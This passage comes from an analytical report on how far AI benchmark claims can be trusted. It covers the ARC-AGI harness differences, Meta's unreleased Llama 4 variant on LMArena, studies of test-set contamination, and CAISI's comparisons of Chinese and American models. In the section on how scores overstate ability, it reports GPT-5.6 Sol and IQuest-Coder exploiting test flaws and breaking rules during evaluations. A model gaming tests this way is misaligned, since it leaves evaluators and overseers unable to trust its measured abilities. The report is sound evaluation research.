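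That experiment makes the launch page's comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% harder to defend. The 92-point gap shrinks to 55 points when both models use the standard harness, but OpenAI's footnote about the harness mentions only Astra. OpenAI already had a score of 38.3% for Sol with the better settings. That score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because it came from the public games, which seem to be easier for Sol than the secret ones, but OpenAI could have included it and explained the difference in a footnote.

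OpenAI's defence of the 99.9% itself is much stronger. The company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and documents them for software developers. Other companies can build something similar. With a harness from the chip company Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes OpenAI's adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, which is true only in the sense that OpenAI's settings work with OpenAI's models.

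The Nvidia result suggests that Astra's 99.9% score is a poor measure of its lead over its rivals. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness on its leaderboard.

OpenAI also reported the score from the reasoning level that did best, as its footnotes disclose. The draft announcement Forlini received before launch gave a score of 98.6%, which is the max-effort result in ARC Prize's table. The published 99.9% is the high-effort result. OpenAI therefore seems to have replaced one genuine result with another that was 1.3 points higher, a small difference compared with the effect of the harness.

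Some of OpenAI's other revisions are harder to excuse. Forlini found that Sol's score on an internal hacking test had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, which OpenAI traced to a reasoning level it doesn't sell for Sol. OpenAI has since restored the 5.5% and the original 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath. The only post-launch changes Forlini found that remain are a 0.2-point coding gain for Astra and higher health scores for two Anthropic models. The revisions look more like the result of a disorganized launch than a plan to inflate the results, although readers on the first evening saw a more flattering table.

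Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are common because the model, the harness and the grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

### Scores for rival models

Developers often copy their rivals' scores instead of running the tests themselves. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the numbers in four launch announcements from the same week and found that the comparison tables combined results from leaderboards, rivals' own reports and the developer's tests. Copying a score is reasonable if the conditions match, but the new model may be tested with the latest harness and carefully chosen settings, while its rivals' scores may be older or come from runs at lower reasoning effort.

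The same model can therefore have different scores in different announcements. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while OpenAI listed the model at 70.2% and Meta listed it at 68.3%. According to OpenAI's footnotes, Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading, which explains part of the difference.

On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Both models scored more than 20 points higher in Meta's table, but Opus 5 led in both tables, so comparisons within one table can hold even when the scores differ between tables. Comparing scores from different tables is much riskier, because the result can depend on which table is used. OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, which is far above the score for Opus 5 in OpenAI's own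 table but well below the one in Meta's.

The same caution applies when people quote an outside score of 29.4% against Moonshot's claim of 50% for Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. Several models are called Kimi K2, and the benchmark has separate results with and without tools such as web search. Tools could easily account for the 21-point gap. It shouldn't count as a failed claim unless both scores come from the same version of the model with the same tools.

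Even a fair test may not support the claim that a model is the best. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top models on ten public leaderboards in language, vision and other fields. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of three checks: its lead was tiny compared with the variation between tasks, it won 60% of the tasks or fewer, or removing a fifth of the tasks or less could reverse the ranking. On the language benchmark that Oh examined most closely, failures were most common among the top ten models, which developers are most likely to call the best.

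### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, when Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, it published a score for a different version that it hadn't released. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle highlighted a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version", according to the blogger Simon Willison. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, bases its ratings on votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

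The Maverick that people could download was a different model from the experimental version that LMArena had tested. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized that version to appeal to voters. When LMArena tested the released version, it did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

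Meta had not broken an explicit rule. LMArena allowed customized models, and Meta had labelled this one experimental, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta said it tries out many variants. But a reader of the announcement would reasonably have assumed that the released model was about as good as the one tested.

According to VentureBeat, Al-Dahle also said it was "simply not true" that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed reports of uneven quality on outside services that had not yet set the model up properly. That is plausible, given how much scores vary between hosts, but it can't explain the LMArena result, where the two versions were different models.

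According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had inside knowledge, but he was also unhappy with Meta's AI work. His account fits what happened on LMArena and doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial that Meta trained on test questions. It also doesn't mean that every Llama 4 score was misleading, since Epoch AI's GPQA result for the released Maverick was within 2.8 points of Meta's claim.

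Meta had tested many other variants on LMArena before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that LMArena let a few large developers test variants privately without publishing every score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in a single month. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on LMArena, but the count doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

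How much a developer gains from this is disputed. A simulation in the paper showed a gain of about 100 rating points from testing 20 variants, enough to win 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a reply that apparently comes from LMArena, reports a simulation with identical models in which the gain was about a tenth as large.

The two results seem to apply to different situations. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 54 points, while a gain of 10 requires only about 5. A standard deviation of 5 points is plausible if the variants are identical and their ratings differ only through luck in the voting. But developers presumably test variants because they differ, so the gain could be much larger than 10 points. Whether it reaches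 100 depends on how much the variants differ.

Arena, as the site now calls itself, argues that the bias from selection disappears quickly as new votes come in. This is true of bias caused by luck, but if a developer picks the variant that voters actually prefer, its rating will stay high. The rating then accurately measures what voters like, which in the case of Llama 4 included long answers and emoticons.

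Large developers also had more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all LMArena data. In their experiment, raising the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The researchers asked LMArena to publish every variant's score and to let each developer test no more than about three at once. LMArena answered that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this lets developers test dozens of variants without disclosing the rest. Arena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still won't see how the rejected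 variants did.

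## Tests on questions developers have not seen

Even if an outside tester reproduces a developer's score exactly, the score can be misleading because the model's training data may have included the questions. Testers can check for this by using comparable questions that the training data could not have included. In studies that did this, scores fell by anywhere from zero to about 40 points. Weaker models usually lost the most, and part of the drop often occurred because the new questions were harder, rather than because the models had memorized the old ones.

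### How a score can overstate ability

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because developers train on much of the public internet, where popular benchmarks are widely posted, often with answers. Its effect on scores can be very large. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which extra training brought a Llama model with only 13 billion parameters roughly level with GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU.

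A developer can also train a model for a benchmark's format without using any of its questions. A model trained on thousands of small Python bugs will get better at fixing small Python bugs, but that gain may not carry over to work that looks different. New questions in the same format won't reveal the problem, because the training helps with those too.

Finally, a model can exploit a flaw in the test, as IQuest-Coder did when it looked up the bug fixes in the test files. Similar behavior made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol nearly useless. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model fails half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws or broke the rules more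 often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Fresh questions would not have solved this problem, which requires someone to read what the model did. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

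### What the remedies can show

One remedy is to rewrite the questions in a public test while keeping the underlying task the same. A lower score on the new version suggests that the model relied on its familiarity with the original. But rewriting may also make the task more confusing, and a model that has memorised how to solve a problem may still recognise the rewritten version.

Testers can also use questions that appeared after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorised these, but they may be harder than the old ones, so testers need a separate measure of difficulty, such as how well people do on both sets. New questions soon become less useful, because the next model may train on them.

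Secret questions stay useful longer, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes like those Epoch AI had to correct in FrontierMath. Testing a closed model also exposes the questions to its developer.

### Grade-school arithmetic in 2024

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. The researchers had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The problems were similar to those in GSM8k, a public set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The researchers kept GSM1k private and held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

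"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" describes several checks that its new problems were similar in difficulty to the old ones in GSM8k. The two sets were matched on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People given 15 minutes on each set solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new set was no harder. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed also did about equally well on both sets.

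Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. A Phi model and a GPT model with similar scores on GSM8k could therefore rank differently on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it.

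Leading developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the affected models could do some arithmetic, such as Phi-2, which lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

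### Old and new mathematics problems

The evidence of memorisation is much more direct for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

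On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero and its accuracy fell to 2%. Its completion rate also fell between two years of AIME, from 20% on the 2024 questions to zero on the 2025 ones.

These recall rates don't show how many points of Qwen's ordinary score came from memory, because a model may remember a problem it could have solved anyway. The team therefore generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. Qwen did worse as the number of steps grew, but it still seemed better at arithmetic than Llama, so its lead in mathematics was probably not just due to memory.

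The same study found that contamination can also mislead researchers about training methods. Other teams had reported that Qwen got better at MATH-500 even when they rewarded its answers at random during training. On the new arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement. The random rewards had apparently helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorized.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, measured the drop for many more models by comparing scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They used human results to adjust for difficulty. If the top 10% of students did worse in 2025, for example, a model of the same standard should do worse too. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected after this adjustment. QwQ-Preview-32B, another Alibaba model, scored about 40 points higher than expected.

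On HMMT, a harder and less famous competition, the gap was much smaller. This fits contamination well, since fewer copies of HMMT problems are online. But new competitions can be contaminated too. The team found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, though most of these were easy. GPT-5's 95% on AIME 2025 also calls for some caution, because OpenAI released the model about six months after the competition.

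More recent results give less reason to doubt the leading models. The same project's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 74% on research-level questions taken from papers that appeared between January and April 2026, a set the project regularly adds to. The model also scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose six problems require full proofs. In the project's 2025 tests, the best score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, also a proof competition, was 38%. Six problems are too few to rank models, but a gain this large on recent problems can't come mainly from memory of old benchmarks.

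### Bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is more exposed to contamination than most tests because its 500 tasks come from popular public software projects that AI developers train on, and the projects' code often still contains the fixes. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, stopped recommending it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some of the tasks.

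*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists individual cases involving GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, so the problem affects at least three major developers. *RepoMirage* (2026) cites a finding that advanced models can name the faulty file up to 76% of the time without seeing how the project is organised, though bug reports often contain clues.

OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model that had never seen the expected fixes would therefore have trouble scoring much above 84%.

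Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to find out how much memorization adds to the scores. They removed a task if the model could complete rare pieces of code from the project, which suggested that it had trained on that project, and if the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. This left only 149 or 174 of the 500 tasks for the best systems.

The top ten entries on the leaderboard in October 2025 used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance. Their scores fell by 4 to 8 points, an average of 6.4, and their order stayed the same apart from a few ties.

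However, the remaining tasks were harder. Those that would take a person one to four hours made up 8% of the full set and 14% of what was left. If every system had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, this alone would have lowered the average score by 2.9 points. That leaves about 3.5 points for memory, and a score on 174 tasks has a standard error of about the same size. Memory seems to have mattered far more for older models. The study reports a relative drop of 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for those from 2025. (A relative drop of 5.2% would take a score of 50% down to 47.4%.)

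Disguising the tasks produced larger drops. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the bug reports, renamed each project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. Software then restored the original names in the model's work for grading.

| Model | Original tasks (%) | Disguised tasks (%) | Drop (points) |
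|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (Google) | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

The Gemini figure isn't comparable with the others, because the team tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. The two OpenAI models swapped places, but the new gap of 0.6 points is too small to mean much. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. By itself, it lowered scores by 6 to 7.4 points for the three models where the team tested it separately. Rewording the bug report lowered scores by at most 2 points.

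To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, the team disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, which weakly supports the memory explanation. Because the model solved only 19 tasks, a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, and random variation could have masked a drop that small. The team also ran this check on just one model.

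The disguise also removes some useful knowledge. Many programmers work with Django, one of the projects in the benchmark, and they benefit if a model is familiar with Django's code. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found signs of such familiarity on newer tasks. The best system solved 23.0% of the tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.9% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. The same system scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, more than twice its overall result on the newer tasks, but that gap is poor evidence of memorisation because the newer tasks may be harder.

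OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The company later reported that leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that gain could be real progress, but because the tasks are public, the scores can't show how much.

### Secret questions

Liang and colleagues built software that makes test questions from new scientific papers every six months. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in gaps or choose the next passage. The researchers keep the questions secret until the test, then publish them and never use them again. They call this a one-time pad, after a code whose key is used only once.

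The measure of overestimation is the gap between a model's public and private scores, divided by the average of the two. A model with 60% on public tests and 20% on the private one would get 1.0. The final figure adds two such ratios, one for tests matched by subject and one for the rest. Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi models had the highest figures, some of them above 1, and their rankings also changed.

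This is weak evidence of memorisation, because reordering sentences is a very different task from answering the questions in public benchmarks. The settings also seem to have greatly lowered some models' scores. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1% and 4% on the ordering questions, although guessing among the four options in the example question would give 25%. Qwen3-14B scored around 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored around 30%. The models could write only 50 tokens, which is hardly enough for a model that reasons before it answers, so many of the low scores probably come from answers that were cut off or in the wrong format.

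The Next Web reports that soon after GPT-6 Astra launched, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its independent Intelligence Index with harder tasks and more private test sets, which it says are meant to prevent gaming. CAISI tests Chinese models on held-out questions, which developers don't have.

A secret set is most informative when the same tester also runs the public one, as a dispute over Qwen3 shows. In July 2025 Alibaba claimed that a new version of the model scored 41.8% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize said it could not reproduce the score on either the public questions or its semi-private ones, and that its results were in line with those of similar models, so the claim remains unconfirmed. If Qwen3 had memorised the public questions, it should have done well on them in ARC Prize's run too. A difference in test setup or an error by Alibaba is therefore a more likely explanation for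 the gap than contamination.

ARC Prize now separates verified scores from self-reported ones on its list of outside submissions, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. It says that it runs and verifies all results on the semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 itself. All other scores are self-reported results on public questions, which ARC Prize checks only in exceptional cases.

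## Chinese and American developers under the same tests

When outsiders repeat a benchmark, they confirm Chinese developers' scores about as closely as American developers' scores. Outside tests give less support to Chinese developers' claims about how their models compare with American rivals. On tests that outsiders chose, several leading Chinese models of 2026 performed like American models five to eight months old, although their developers' own results put them within about two months of the leaders.

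### Repeated scores by country

Donahue's 194 pairs, in which developers' scores averaged 5.0 points above outside ones, include Chinese and American developers. SPAR Research found no significant difference in this gap between the two countries. The p-value is 0.29 on the project's home page and 0.13 on SPAR Research's page about the project. The 0.13 comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the gaps by size and checks whether one group's gaps tend to rank higher. Neither p-value is below 0.05, and the two may come from different versions of the data.

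A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the two groups are equally accurate, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. If each country supplied half of the pairs and the gaps have a standard deviation of 11 points, as the interval around Donahue's average implies, the difference between the two countries' averages would have a standard error of 11 × √(1/97 + 1/97), or about 1.6 points. Even if Chinese developers overstated their scores by 3 points more than American ones, a comparison of averages would give a p-value above 0.05 about half the time. An uneven split between the countries would make a difference even harder to detect.

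SPAR also acknowledges that its method can't detect distillation (training a model on another model's answers) or training on benchmark questions. Memorising the questions raises a model's score in both the developer's tests and the outsider's, so Donahue's comparison can show whether published scores are reproducible, but not whether the models are as good as those scores suggest.

The few other cases are mixed. In Epoch AI's GPQA comparison, the claimed scores for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 averaged 0.1 points above Epoch's scores, and the five American claims averaged 1.6 points above. But ARC Prize could not reproduce Alibaba's ARC-AGI-1 score. None of this is a good reason to discount a Chinese developer's score on a particular benchmark more heavily than an American developer's.

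### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro and concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the results. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out tests. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize. For hacking, CAISI used CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University.

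| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check this setup for mistakes, it ran GPQA Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's published score. The disagreement about the model's level therefore comes mainly from the choice of tests.

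The comparison with Opus 4.6 makes this clear. V4 Pro scored higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a set of science problems. It was one point behind on GPQA Diamond and five behind on SWE-bench Verified. On the other three benchmarks, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report, it was 14 to 17 points behind. (The CTF-Archive-Diamond score is the least certain, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.)

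DeepSeek didn't necessarily hide bad results, and it could not have run PortBench, which is private. V4 Pro may be better at exam questions than at long practical tasks, or DeepSeek may have trained it with the best-known benchmarks in mind, and CAISI's results fit both explanations.

CAISI also compared the cost of using the model, which is separate from DeepSeek's disputed training costs. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

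### From scores to months

CAISI combines its benchmarks into one figure with item response theory, a method that was originally for scoring people's exams. The method treats each model as a student with a capability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For its evaluation of V4 Pro, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

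The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. In this formula they equal e^(θ − δ), so a given lead in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times V4 Pro's (3^(460/200) ≈ 12). GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 92% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, and about a 57% chance if V4 Pro's is 10%.

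The difference in overall benchmark scores usually looks smaller. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, scores of 71% and 32% amount to only about a fivefold difference in the odds of solving a challenge, partly because the challenges vary in difficulty, and both models solve the easiest ones and fail the hardest.

CAISI then calculates the capability lag, which is how long ago the leading models first matched a given model's current performance. It plots each country's leading models by release date and capability, and fits a straight line to each group. The American line reaches a given level about eight months before the Chinese one.

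A single capability figure works best when a model is about equally good at everything, but V4 Pro is stronger in some fields than others. CAISI weights its five fields equally. Giving more weight to science and mathematics would presumably shorten the lag, but the mathematics tests barely distinguish these models, since all four in the table scored at least 90% on each one.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

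CAISI had found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. In CAISI's tests, Kimi scored 93.1% in mathematics, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5, and was about three points behind GPT-5 on GPQA. But on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI compared Kimi's scores only with those of rival models, not with Moonshot's own figures.

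The next evaluation did include a developer's claims. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026.

Z.ai also claimed that GLM-5.2's capability was "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old at the time. The test results supported this claim much less than the first. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, against 87.1%. On PortBench, it was also well behind the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had limited its claim to comparisons at similar token use. CAISI set the same token limit for every model, but the models may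 have used different amounts within it.

Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The research firm SemiAnalysis reached a similar result with different tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four benchmarks of coding, research and office work and found that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5.2.

### Kimi K3

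Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. In Moonshot's results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* also describes K3 as generally ahead of Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5 in those results.

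The first outside rankings supported this. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* lists K3 second on the testing firm Vals AI's index and third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Fable 5 and Sol.

Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent. None of the 35 tested hacking, biology or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. In Epoch AI's preliminary results on FrontierMath, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

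UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, jointly tested K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

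The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack makes the target run code the attacker chooses. K3 never managed this, while the strongest models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, so they call the results preliminary. The results count against the idea that K3 had caught up in general, but they don't contradict Moonshot's 35 scores.

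K3's lag depends heavily on the index. It was about 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and about five months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks, according to estimates by scaling01. The five-month estimate is less certain because scaling01 had to calculate K3's score from incomplete results. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index.

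The two earlier models show the same split. Their Artificial Analysis figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, in which yaroslavvb looked for the earliest closed model with the same score as each.

| Model | Lag on Artificial Analysis's index (months) | Lag on other tests (months) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | 8 (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 6 (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 5 (Epoch Capabilities Index) |

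Some comparisons express the gap as a percentage instead, which is much harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, based on Arena ratings of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often any model wins. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

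SPAR Research's gap of 1.4% to 6.8% has a similar problem, because the percentages come from three different scales. SPAR Research says the lowest figure, from its own index, is low because the index leaves out self-reported scores. But the highest figure comes from Artificial Analysis, which also runs its own tests, so the difference in scales is a more likely explanation.

### The gap in December 2026

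Moonshot announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026 and released its weights in early November. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprints the company's results, in which K3.1 Pro does better than Claude Fable 5.1 on 28 of the 40 benchmarks with scores for both models.

The two models are also level on an outside index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, the same score Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights.

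Moonshot's table also includes tests on which K3.1 Pro clearly lost. It scored 39.4% on HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 55.1% for Fable 5.1. On Program Bench, a coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 53.5%. In Agent Arena, which rates models by how real users' sessions go, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better model comes out. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, and the new Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Two people can therefore give different lags for the same model because they measured on different days. They can also count from different starting dates. Raschka counts from the release of the weights, which for K3 was due up to 11 days after the announcement. Partly because of this and partly because he used a different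 index, his lag for K3 is 95 days, about twice scaling01's 1.5 months.

By coincidence, one forecast also had the gap closing on 3 December. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a straight line through the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index until the lag reached zero. He didn't take this forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

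Raschka's figures also show why it is hard to separate the effect of a model's country from that of its openness. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. The leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese models in these comparisons are open-weight, so a gap between countries is also largely a gap between closed and open models.

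In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that the lag could grow again, to as much as nine months, because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that the gap between American and Chinese models widens on CAISI's chart but stays roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index.

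Some of CAISI's choices do favour American models. When it measured the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it turned off their outer layer of safeguards so that they would refuse fewer tasks. This is a sensible way to test what a model can do, but ordinary customers have to use the models with the safeguards on. CAISI's wording can also be ungenerous. It called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, although in its own table Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, and DeepSeek scored 36.7%.

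The choice of reference model can also change a conclusion. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, it found that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini. That was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed much worse than V4 Pro or cost much more per token. This rule seems fair, but a comparison with a single model is weak evidence for a general claim about cost. The estimate of the lag has less of this problem because it uses 35 models.

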